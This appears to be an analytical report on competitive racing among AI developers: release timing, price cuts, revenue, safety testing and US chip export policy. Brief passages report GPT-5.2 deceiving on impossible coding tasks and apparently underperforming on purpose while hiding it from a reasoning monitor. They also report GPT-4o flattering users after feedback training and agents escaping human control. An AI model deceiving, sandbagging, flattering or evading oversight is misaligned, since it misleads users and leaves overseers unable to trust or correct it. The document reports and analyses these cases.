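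OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which accompanied GPT-5.2, adds tests of deception, factual errors and hidden instructions in emails. It includes scores for dangerous capabilities and says that OpenAI assessed the final versions. Outside organizations also tested the model, Irregular for hacking and Apollo Research for scheming against its developers. One would expect fewer tests if OpenAI had cut corners, although a longer report doesn't prove that anybody spent longer testing. GPT-5.2 may also have needed more tests because it was a bigger change.

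Its results were mixed:

| Test | Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers in hard mental-health conversations | Thinking | 68.4% | 91.5% | Better |
| Acceptable answers to users who depend on it emotionally | Thinking | 78.5% | 95.5% | Better |
| Deception in ordinary use | Thinking | 7.7% | 1.6% | Better |
| Deception on coding tasks designed to be impossible | Thinking | 17.6% | 25.6% | Worse |
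| Answers about an image that isn't there | Thinking | 34.1% | 54.0% | Worse |
| Jailbreaks resisted | Instant | 97.6% | 87.8% | Worse |

(The image row is for prompts that left the model free to say it couldn't answer.)

OpenAI blamed part of the fall in jailbreak resistance on grading errors and said it would investigate the rest for future updates. It therefore launched the model with a known weakness that more time might have fixed. This practice may be unwise, but OpenAI had followed it before the code red. It launched GPT-5.1 with known regressions, including on harassment and sexual content, before Gemini 3 came out.

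On April 24, 2026, 134 days after the launch, OpenAI added a section to the GPT-5.2 system card on how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. The updated card says that detection was somewhat harder than with GPT-5, and that in some tests the model appeared to underperform deliberately without revealing this in its reasoning. The GPT-5.1 document had no such tests, so OpenAI hadn't dropped them, but the public used GPT-5.2 for four months without knowing about the problem.

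Altman's request in the memo for "better use of user signals" raised a different safety concern. These signals include one-click feedback on ChatGPT's answers. Schechner and colleagues report that training on such feedback had helped make an earlier model, GPT-4o, so flattering that people accused it of worsening severe mental-health problems. The training had also greatly increased daily use. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects.

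Competition for users could therefore make a model less safe even if the developer ran every planned test and kept to its schedule, because competition affects what the developer trains the model to do. GPT-5.2 improved on emotional dependence, but OpenAI had largely finished the model before the memo, so any harm from the new instruction would more likely appear in later models.

Mowshowitz saw no sign of recklessness in the GPT-5.2 launch, but he worried that a company releasing a new model every month might stop giving each one proper attention.

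### Google after ChatGPT

Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Google was then widely regarded as the leader in AI research, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. But it had no comparable chatbot on the market. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and 100 million monthly users in two months. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that ChatGPT could threaten Search, the core of Google's advertising business.

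Google had a strong position in research but still reacted to a rival's sudden popularity. Its revenue hadn't fallen yet, and price wasn't the reason. In 2023 it merged its two AI laboratories and put thousands of people under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, returned to work on AI.

Pichai said in 2025 that Google might otherwise have launched its own chatbot a few months later. Google had held the product back, he said, because "it still had a lot of issues at that time." Goldman recounts that problems persisted after Google introduced its first Gemini model in December 2023. Gemini produced historically absurd pictures, and Google's AI search summaries included advice to eat glue and rocks.

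There is little evidence that a rushed release caused these failures, though they look like it. Kahn and colleagues trace the pictures to a clumsy attempt to stop the model from producing toxic images, so Google had done safety work, but badly. The failures also came more than a year after ChatGPT, so Google had time to run any test it wanted. Without a record of the tests Google planned, nobody can tell whether it skipped any because of OpenAI.

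### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek, which had already matched GPT-4o, released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1. Windows Central's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI declared code red multiple times* emphasizes how little R1 cost to develop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, responded publicly that the company would bring some releases forward. In December he revealed that it had also declared a code red over DeepSeek (Rogelberg, 2025, *Sam Altman says he's '0%' excited to be CEO of a public company*).

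DeepSeek hardly affected OpenAI's position with users. According to Cohen and colleagues, ChatGPT's daily phone users grew by an average of 1.2 million a day in the first quarter of 2025. At the end of that year, DeepSeek, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and Grok together had only about 9% of daily users. OpenAI was therefore reacting to a rival that had nearly caught up on capability at a much lower cost, and perhaps to the prospect of losing users later.

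Altman's January remark is good evidence of racing pressure, because he named a rival and promised earlier releases. Measuring how much earlier would require the original release dates, and he did not say whether OpenAI had shortened any safety tests. Amodei, responding for Anthropic, called for export controls on chips and discussed R1 mainly in terms of which country led in AI.

OpenAI had earlier called a code red over Anthropic's Claude, so it has reacted to companies with very different strengths. Altman expects one or two code reds a year "for a long time". In Kantrowitz's *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win*, he calls them "relatively low stakes" and says that DeepSeek and Gemini 3 both exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's product strategy. If he is right, a code red is more a routine way to focus a large company than a state of emergency. But he had reason to play down the alarm, because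 OpenAI was trying to raise money.

### OpenAI's response to losing the revenue lead

By August 2026, OpenAI was behind on a different measure, annualized revenue. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion, while OpenAI's was about $40 billion. OpenAI again cut side projects, this time winding down Sora and a partnership with Disney rather than pausing them.

At the same time, Altman said that OpenAI was slowing down because safety mattered more than momentum (ThePrint, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down*, 2026). A simple theory of racing predicts that a company that has lost its lead will speed up. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had to fix problems that its earlier haste had exposed, so the case doesn't refute the theory. But it shows that a company can, in the same month, drop products because a rival is ahead and slow its research for other reasons.

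### Whether users were leaving

When Altman worried about Google in December 2025, he assumed that its gains would come at ChatGPT's expense. Cohen and colleagues tested this assumption with data on seven AI apps from May 2023 to December 2025. They compared the 30 days before each of 15 major launches with the 30 days after. Total daily users across all the apps rose every time, by an average of 13.7%. ChatGPT gained users when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude gained users when OpenAI released o3.

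Over the whole period, ChatGPT's share of daily users fell from 89% to about 79%, but its number of users rose from 122 million to 392 million. Google gained nearly three percentage points of share in total around the three Gemini launches in the study.

The study acknowledges that it can't show that launches caused the growth. Its figures imply that the market grew to about 3.6 times its original size, or roughly 4% a month on average, so perhaps a third of the 13.7% would have happened without a launch. The launches also overlap. Fifteen separate increases of 13.7% would make the market nearly seven times as large, so unless it shrank between launches, the study must count some growth more than once.

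The data also don't track individual people. Someone who keeps ChatGPT but asks Gemini half of their questions still counts as a user of both. The data leave out business contracts too, where OpenAI's losses may have been larger.

ChatGPT's daily web visits barely changed between October and November 2025, although its traffic worried observers at the time. Total visits fell from about 6 billion to 5.84 billion, but October is a day longer, so the daily average was about 194 million in October and 195 million in November. Gemini's daily visits rose by about 18% over the same period. OpenAI had reason to be concerned, since ChatGPT had stopped growing on this measure while its rival was growing quickly. But it may have reacted to a loss of users that mostly didn't happen, much as the United States built missiles in response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist.

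### Releases that come close together

Rival companies often launch models within days of each other. The table lists some major releases from two busy periods.

| Date | Release | Days since the date above |
|---|---|---|
| November 12, 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | |
| November 18, 2025 | Google's Gemini 3 | 6 |
| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 23 |
| October 28, 2026 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users | (new period) |
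| November 4, 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, downloadable version | 7 |
| By November 11, 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 7 |
| By November 17, 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 6 |
| November 18, 2026 | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 1 |

(For Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the dates are when testers had already ranked them, so they may have come out slightly earlier.)

In the autumn of 2026, these companies released five models in three weeks. At that pace some launches will look like replies by coincidence, and a rough calculation shows how many. Suppose a company has four rivals, each of which releases a model every six weeks on a schedule of its own. The chance that a given rival launches in the week after the company does is 7/42, or one in six. The chance that at least one of the four does so is

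1 − (5/6)⁴ ≈ 52%

About half of all launches would therefore seem to get a reply within a week. If each rival released a model every four weeks, the figure would be 68%.

A short gap between a company's own releases doesn't prove it was reacting to a rival either. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 29 days after GPT-5.1, which looks hurried next to the 97 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But Wikipedia's *GPT-5.2* dates GPT-5.3-Codex to February 5, 2026, and GPT-5.4 to March 5, 28 days later. Both came after the planned end of the code red. Either the pressure had become permanent or monthly releases had become normal for other reasons, such as faster development.

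Companies can also launch at similar times because something affects all of them, such as new chips or an upcoming holiday. Governments can change the timing too. In June 2026 Altman told staff that OpenAI would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to, according to The Information. Someone who knew only the launch dates might have attributed that delay to caution or to trouble with the model.

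Planned release dates are much better evidence than actual ones. The Verge's report on GPT-5.2 compares the launch with an earlier plan, though OpenAI disputes the report. An event study could cover many launches by checking whether companies were more likely to release a model in the two weeks after each loss of first place than in an ordinary two-week period. It would also have to count releases that companies postponed because the model wasn't good enough to regain first place.

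Such a study would need many cases. A company that releases a model every six weeks has a one-in-three chance of launching in any two-week period. If being overtaken doubled that chance, a researcher would need about 16 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If it raised the chance only to one in two, the researcher would need about 65. First place changes hands often enough to supply that many cases within a few years, but many of the changes would be too close together to treat as independent.

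## How companies respond to cheaper rivals and to revenue

A company that loses the capability lead may need months to train a better model, but it can match a lower price within hours. Price changes therefore show more clearly than test scores when one company is reacting to another. It is harder to tell whether these reactions affected safety work.

### List prices in 2026

On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%. Luna's input price had matched that of Anthropic's cheapest model and was now a fifth of it (Willison, 2026). More cuts followed in the autumn. The table gives list prices per million tokens, mostly from Willison (2026).

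| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | $3.00 | $15.00 | |
| July 30 | GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | 80% cut |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | About 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5, by Anthropic's figure |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | Half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol |
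| September 22 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | Half the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna |
| October 7 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 90% below Haiku 4.5 |
| October 23 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | $2.00 | $10.00 | A third below Kimi K3 |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | 20% below Fable 5.1 |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | 20% below GPT-6 Astra |
| December 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | $4.00 | $20.00 | Double the launch price |

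Chinese developers had started cutting prices earlier. Xiaomi lowered some prices by as much as 99% in May, according to Minevich. But in September GPT-6 Luna's input price fell below DeepSeek V4 Flash's August price of $0.14, so the cheapest models were no longer necessarily Chinese. Among stronger models, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro at the price OpenAI had charged for GPT-6 Sol for the previous month. That was half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, though Franzen (2026) adds in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that DeepSeek and Xiaomi were still cheaper.

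### When a cheap model writes more

Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra show how extra tokens use up part of a price advantage. Kimi K3's input and output prices were both 30% of Astra's. Both companies also took 90% off stored text that the model reads again, so that price had the same ratio. If Kimi K3 had used the same tokens as Astra on Artificial Analysis' tests, where Astra's bill was $5,324, it would have cost

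0.30 × $5,324 ≈ $1,597

The actual bill was $3,658, or 2.3 times the expected amount. A customer who expected to save 70% would have saved 31%, and would have got a model that scored 44 instead of 53 on the index of the time.

Most of the extra cost can come from reading. On a set of long office tasks, Kimi K3 cost $10.57 per task, more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). It wrote about 120,000 tokens per task, which cost only $1.80 at its output price. But it took 83 turns to finish a typical task, and an AI agent usually rereads its earlier work on every turn. The later K3.1 Pro was also wordy, with an output of 150 million tokens on the main tests against a median of 87 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

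### How much use moved to cheaper models

Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that Chinese models processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22. It was the 30th week in a row in which they processed more tokens than American models, so the run began in the week ending May 3. In mid-September, Chinese models processed 61 trillion of 127 trillion tokens and American models processed 22 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.

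These national totals probably cover only the most popular models. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that use of Chinese models grew by 51% in one week in early October. That is a rise of 29 trillion tokens, but use of the whole platform rose by only 6 trillion. Either customers stopped using many other models that week, or some Chinese models entered the ranking and their existing use began to count toward the total.

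A falling share also doesn't mean American companies were losing business. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that weekly use grew from 5.4 trillion tokens in early December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026. If American models had 70% of the tokens at the start and 10% at the end, their use still grew more than sixfold. Agents sent 79% of the tokens by November, up from 19%, and they use many tokens because they reread their own work.

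Some customers also moved to a cheaper model from the same company. Willison quotes the developer Drew Breunig, who found Anthropic's Fable incredible but so expensive that people began to work out which jobs needed it. Nolan (2026) reports in *What AI slowdown?* that businesses were similarly moving towards models like Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic still earns revenue from a customer who moves from Fable to Opus, but at a lower price.

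### What the American companies did about it

AI companies have cut prices and released smaller models. 董's *同日推出"廉价模型"，OpenAI和Anthropic开打"价格战"* attributes the September cuts to pressure from Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic's wish to win customers before selling shares, and OpenAI's slow growth early in the year. OpenAI said it cut prices in July because it had used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite the code that runs its models, which lowered the cost of serving customers by 20%. That saving would cover the 20% cut OpenAI made the same day to its mid-range model, Terra, but is far too small to cover the 80% cut to Luna.

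The prices suggest that American companies were watching each other at least as closely as they watched China. Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models about an hour apart on September 22. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember then launched at the same price as GPT-6 Luna. In November, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-6.2 Astra to match the price Anthropic had set for Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. Companies like round numbers, so some of these matches could be chance, but the subscription offers are harder to explain that way. In October, Anthropic gave its $100, $200 and $500 subscribers credits worth as much as their subscriptions for building software on its models, and by the end of the month OpenAI was offering almost exactly the same deal.

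Amazon responded by releasing its own open-weight model, Ergo, in December 2026. In August, Minevich had called for American open-weight models that could compete with the Chinese ones. Amazon can afford to give a model away more easily than OpenAI can, because it also earns money by renting out computers and selling other companies' models through its cloud service.

These reactions are quick and well documented, but they are changes to prices and products. The closest link to safety work is the number of models that need testing. OpenAI released at least seven versions of GPT-6 between September 3 and November 17, several of them to fill a price tier. A company could test seven models as carefully as one if it had enough staff or if the models were very similar. It could also give the same testers less time for each model.

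### Revenue, share listings and spending

By August 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion, more than double its April figure, and OpenAI's was about $40 billion. Both companies still needed money to pay much larger bills. In April, Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had missed its targets for revenue and users. OpenAI had been planning for years of losses and hoped to break even by 2030.

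*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, about 13 times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August. Other companies, such as cloud providers, will do much of the spending, but it will be profitable only if customers eventually pay for it.

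Both companies also planned to sell shares to the public. In September, Anthropic was aiming for an autumn listing that investors expected to be one of the largest ever in technology, while OpenAI said it was unlikely to list before 2027. Lower prices complicate investors' decisions. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Nolan that investors who are optimistic about AI assume better models will cost more, and that the price war is making it harder for the companies to profit.

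### How income could weaken safety work

Serving customers takes computer chips that safety researchers could use, and price cuts can leave those researchers with even fewer. After an 80% price cut, a company has to sell five times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. If the cost of serving each token falls by only 20%, the company's total serving costs quadruple. Companies don't publish how they divide their chips, so outsiders can't tell whether safety research gets fewer as a result. If the chips come from capability research instead, the race slows down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that companies should stop putting their vast computing power into improving models.

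Investors could also push a company to release models sooner. Mills argues that companies valued in the trillions have to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. While a company is private, its chief executive can resist this pressure. When an OpenAI investor asked about projected revenue, Altman offered to find a buyer for the investor's shares. Once a company is listed, shareholders can sell at any time, and everyone can see the share price fall if they do.

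On September 19, 董's outlet, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, ran a headline saying that GPT-6 Astra had taken a 13% share in two weeks and that Anthropic was considering responding with a new model before its listing. Opus 5.5 came out three days later. If the headline was right, a shift in deployment share influenced the launch date. But Anthropic must have trained the model well before then, and it told Nolan that Opus 5.5 had gone through its most rigorous alignment testing so far. Alignment testing checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The case is therefore fair evidence of racing pressure, but not of cuts to safety work.

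Customers may object to the safeguards themselves. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 launched with adjusted safety interventions and new privacy protections for businesses, and groups these with other updates that address customer concerns. Zarkesh, the former Anthropic employee, likewise believed that competition made the company drop its plan to end zero data retention. These are the closest links between revenue and safeguards, because the safeguards changed. They don't prove that Anthropic became less careful, since fixing a filter that blocks too much harmless work can please customers without helping attackers.

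### How income could strengthen it

Businesses have practical reasons to want a well-behaved model. A company that gives an AI agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to delete them or invent results. Anthropic evidently thinks good behavior attracts customers, since it promoted Opus 5.5 partly on its testing. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that government customers have to shop around for compliance as well as price. But customers and researchers don't always mean the same thing by safety. Mills notes that some customers consider open-weight models safer, perhaps because they can run the model and keep their data on their own machines. This doesn't stop someone else from using the same model for an attack.

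Legal liability might also discourage companies from racing and cutting safety work. President Trump and others have pointed to the threat of civil or criminal penalties for companies that sell unsafe products, but there is little evidence so far that this threat works. It would deter a rich company with a lot to lose more than one that will run out of money unless its next model succeeds.

Income can also pay for safety research. Anthropic moved many capability researchers to safety work in autumn 2026, when its revenue was high, but it could have done so with less money. To show that revenue caused such a change, a company would have to publish its safety spending over several years, including years when revenue was low.

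The kind of revenue probably matters more than the amount. In Gan's model, a lab has more reason to be careful when it would keep its income in second place, and more reason to hurry when that income goes to the winner. Several business leaders told Axios that their technology teams avoid long commitments to one model so that they can switch. If that is typical, much of the $65 billion is closer to income that goes to the winner, and Anthropic could lose it by falling behind.

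### Decisions that cost revenue

Amodei has written that Anthropic gave up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Outside sources confirm some of these decisions but not the resulting losses.

In September 2026, Anthropic limited its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, Axios reported. Some other customers would surely have paid for it. But Anthropic put Claude Fable 5.1 on general sale the same day, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so it lost only the additional sales that Mythos would have brought in.

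Anthropic also stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, wherever they operate. Amodei has put the cost at several hundred million dollars, a figure outsiders can't check without the company's customer records. Anthropic's annualized revenue was roughly $9 billion at the end of 2025. A loss of $300 million would have been about 3% of that, and a larger share of the revenue it actually collected that year, because sales grew quickly during the year. The company gave up a meaningful amount of money, but one it could afford. The ban was aimed more at keeping American AI out of Chinese hands than at safety testing.

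OpenAI also gave up sales when it limited GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the US government's request. The limit began on June 26, 2026, and Willison (2026) quotes an announcement that covers all three versions, including the cheap Luna. Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.6 as launching in the eight days before July 17, so the delay lasted between two and three weeks. This case is better evidence that a government can delay a release than that a company will do so voluntarily.

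All of these decisions left the companies with plenty to sell, so we can't tell from them what a company would do if safety required it to withdraw the model that earned most of its money.

### Whether the warnings protect income

On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for leading laboratories to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, quickly agreed. Critics soon accused the companies of using safety to protect their income. The headline of *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says the big American labs were warning of danger "just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge". In *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026), some critics who are more worried about competition within the United States say the safety campaign would sideline American companies that favour open models.

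Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) calls market dominance the "ulterior motive" and notes that the same companies were still adding computing power, launching models and preparing to go public. The Chinese state owns Global Times and wants Chinese AI companies to succeed, but this observation about the companies' activities is accurate. OpenAI and Anthropic released their cheaper models ten days after Amodei's essay.

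The charge has some force because a law requiring safeguards that depend on the developer could end the sale of cheap open-weight models while changing little at OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that runs its own model can monitor customers, block accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but a developer can do none of this once people have downloaded the parameters. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall sees the popularity of open-weight models as exposing the limits of such safeguards.

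Timing is weaker evidence. Chinese models had been ahead on OpenRouter for more than four months when Amodei wrote his essay, so the commercial threat came before the essay. But AI agents had also escaped human control in a series of accidents that summer, so worry about either revenue or accidents would have given a company reason to speak up in September.

Groups that don't sell AI models were also alarmed. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and others in a letter to the Senate. They warned that advanced AI poses catastrophic risks and asked for binding standards written by the government, because AI companies "cannot be trusted" to write the rules. These groups agree with the companies that AI is dangerous, and with the critics that the companies have a conflict of interest.

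A slowdown would also be an odd way to protect income from cheap rivals. Moonshot's three-month lag would shrink if American companies paused and it didn't, and customers would have less reason to pay extra for American models. A pause makes commercial sense only if something holds the rivals back too, such as an agreement with China, tighter chip controls or a law against open models. Anthropic delayed its next large training run before any of these was in place, which is hard to explain by income alone.

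The financial motive probably affects the rules a company proposes more than whether it believes AI is dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy promised a pause if safeguards fell behind, long before Chinese models took the lead on OpenRouter. People who favor open models have interests too. Akshay Krishnaswamy of Palantir, which sells software built on AI models, told Mills that open models are one way to make AI safe. Open models would also lower Palantir's costs.

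### Safety testing of cheap and expensive models

Opus 5.5 cost 60% less per token than Fable 5.1, but Nolan reports that it launched with the same level of protection against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and AI development, and that outside groups evaluated it. This doesn't fit the idea that low prices lead companies to test less, which would predict weaker safeguards on a company's cheaper models. Anthropic says the two models perform at about the same level, so its safeguards seem to depend on what a model can do, which is how its safety framework is supposed to work.

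Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much as Opus 5.5, and Moonshot protected it differently. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, the company removed cybersecurity material from part of the training data and from the reinforcement learning exercises because it was going to publish the weights. On Moonshot's own test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, the score fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. Moonshot gave up some capability in exchange for one of the few protections that still work when people run a model on their own computers.

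Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher than Kimi K3 on cybersecurity in the independent results Franzen reports, with 95% on one test, up from 58%, and 64% on a broader index, up from 41%. Better general coding skills probably made up for much of what Moonshot had removed. Moonshot's Kimi launch post opens with coding, 3D modelling and financial research. Anthropic also promoted Opus 5.5 first on performance and cost, then on alignment testing.

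Price is a poor explanation for the difference. GPT-6 Sol has the same list price as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but OpenAI runs Sol on its own servers and can cut off a customer who misuses it. Moonshot gave up that power when it published Kimi's weights on November 4, whatever price it charged. The two companies also answer to different governments and sell to different customers. A fairer study would compare closed models from one company at several prices, or open-weight models from several companies at the same price, and count the tests each developer ran before release.

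## What governments say winning means, and what they act on

Governments rarely train or release frontier models, but they can react to a rival by restricting its supplies, helping their own companies sell abroad, or loosening the rules those companies follow. Most of these acts are public and dated, which makes them easier to study than a decision inside a laboratory. The motives are harder to establish, because a chip licence can be a concession in a trade negotiation as well as a move in the AI race.

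### Market share as the definition of winning

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, gave the clearest official definition of winning in September 2025. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reports that he described a race over the whole AI "stack" of chips, models and applications. The aim is for most of the world to use the American stack, for economic and security reasons, and "the metric is market share." The idea was already popular in the industry. Six months earlier, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had told an Axios event that the winner would be "building the AI rails for the world".

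Krishnan suggested measuring that share by counting tokens. Axios objected that this would be very hard in practice, particularly for Chinese systems. China's National Data Administration did publish a total in August 2025, putting the country's use at more than 30 trillion tokens a day. A month earlier, Google had announced that its products processed 980 trillion a month, or about 32 trillion a day. If the two figures count the same things, which nobody has shown, Google was handling about as many tokens as all of China. The AI summaries that Google's search page writes without users asking for them probably make up a good part of its total.

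OpenRouter's weekly figures are more consistent but cover much less. It handled 210 trillion tokens in a week of November 2026, or 30 trillion a day, the same daily total that China alone had reported fifteen months earlier.

The stack also has several layers, so a single sale can count towards both countries' market shares. A company in Brazil that runs Moonshot's Kimi on Nvidia chips in an Amazon data centre is using American hardware and a Chinese model. Calculating one market share for the whole stack would require deciding how much weight to give each layer, and Krishnan's definition doesn't include these weights.

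If officials based their decisions on token share, they would probably have responded when Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter in May 2026. There is little evidence that they did. In July a Commerce Department official, David Fogel, called AI "a race America has to win", according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). As evidence of progress, he cited 78 groups' applications to a government export programme, three times as many as the department had expected. The number of applications shows how much American companies want help with selling, but is little evidence of what foreign customers use.

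### What the Action Plan and the export programme measure

Two months before Krishnan spoke, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) set out the administration's strategy. It includes several ideas of what winning means and doesn't rank them.

| Measure | Goal in the plan | Main actions |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lead | "The most powerful AI systems in the world" | Remove regulations, fund research |
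| Deployment share abroad | The "largest AI ecosystem", with allies building on American technology | Export the full stack, encourage American open-weight models |
| Adoption at home | A "try-first" culture in industry and government | Test sites for new uses, regular comparisons with rival countries' militaries |
| Computing power | Keep the lead in data centres and chips | Faster permits, more electricity, stricter export controls |

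The plan sets no numerical target for any of these, and no goal for cost per token or AI companies' revenue. An online summary of *America's AI Action Plan* puts more weight on use, saying that growth and jobs ultimately come from how a technology is used.

The plan also gives a reason for safety testing that depends on being ahead. Because America leads in capability, its models are likely to show dangerous abilities first. The White House therefore wanted government evaluators to test whether these models could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A country that was behind could learn about some of these dangers by watching the leader.

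On the day the plan came out, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), to promote AI exports. The order calls for both frontier capability and worldwide adoption, but its policy section and the measures it sets up deal only with adoption. Groups of companies had to offer a package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and name the countries they wanted to sell to. The government could then support them with loans, loan guarantees, political risk insurance and investment.

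The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on November 16, 2026, almost sixteen months later. They get help from American diplomats, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI.) In a further phase, which takes applications from November 30, companies can seek support for single deals without offering the full stack. That makes sense if the goal is more sales, but it weakens the original idea of tying customers to American technology at every layer.

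To win share this way, the programme must also change what customers buy. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the administration could end up approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. Salesforce's technology supported government work in more than 30 countries before the Commerce Department chose it. If Salesforce expands to another country, officials will be able to claim a success, but nobody will know whether the company needed their help.

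### Selling chips to China, or withholding them

American chip policy has followed two theories with opposite implications. One is that computing power produces capability, so the United States should deny it to China to keep American models ahead. The other is that every American chip sold in China takes a sale from Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, so the United States should sell chips there.

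Amodei and Krishnan argued the two sides on the same afternoon in September 2025. Axios reports that Amodei called selling chips self-defeating even for someone who only wants market share, because Chinese developers can use American chips, including older ones, to build better models that then compete with American models around the world. Krishnan replied that sales by American companies take revenue from Huawei and so slow its technical progress.

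The disagreement depends partly on what limits China's chipmakers and its AI developers. Krishnan's argument works if Huawei could make more chips but lacks customers. If Huawei already sells every chip it can make, which is quite plausible given export controls on chipmaking machines, Nvidia's sales take little business from it and simply add to China's computing power. Amodei's argument works if Chinese AI developers are short of chips, but it is somewhat weaker if they can rent the same chips in Malaysia or Singapore.

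The two risks also differ in timing. Better Chinese models could appear within a year of a chip sale, while a richer Huawei might need five or ten years to catch up with Nvidia. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough in AI soon should therefore worry more about the models, and someone who expects a long commercial contest should worry more about Huawei. In the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, Amodei assumes a more decisive race than Krishnan does.

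The government has gone back and forth between the two theories.

| Date | American act | Theory it fits |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales of the most advanced AI chips to China | Deny computing power |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the ban | Deny computing power |
| July 2025 | Allows the H20 again | Hold market share |
| December 2025 | Agrees to sales of the much faster H200, in exchange for 25% of the proceeds | Hold market share, and raise money |
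| November 16, 2026 | Restricts exports to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Deny computing power |
| November 2026 | Agrees to export tens of billions of dollars of chips to Qatar | Hold market share |

The H20 decisions are the most revealing because, as Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, only three months separate them. China's models didn't become less threatening between April and July, but China had meanwhile restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American factories need. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the chips to a deal over those magnets. He also gave a market-share reason, saying Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology. The government's cut of the sales fits neither theory well. Axios points out that taking money from Nvidia leaves an American company with less to spend on staying ahead.

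Licence records show how many AI chips the US approved for China as it loosened export controls. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under export-control law to publish the records, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies asked to send 3.4 million chips and the Commerce Department approved 879,868, about 26%. CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) says the approvals came within six months.

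Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though the department added some approved buyers only after they had their licences. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, so the government approved chips for one of America's strongest competitors for market share in AI models, the outcome Amodei had warned about.

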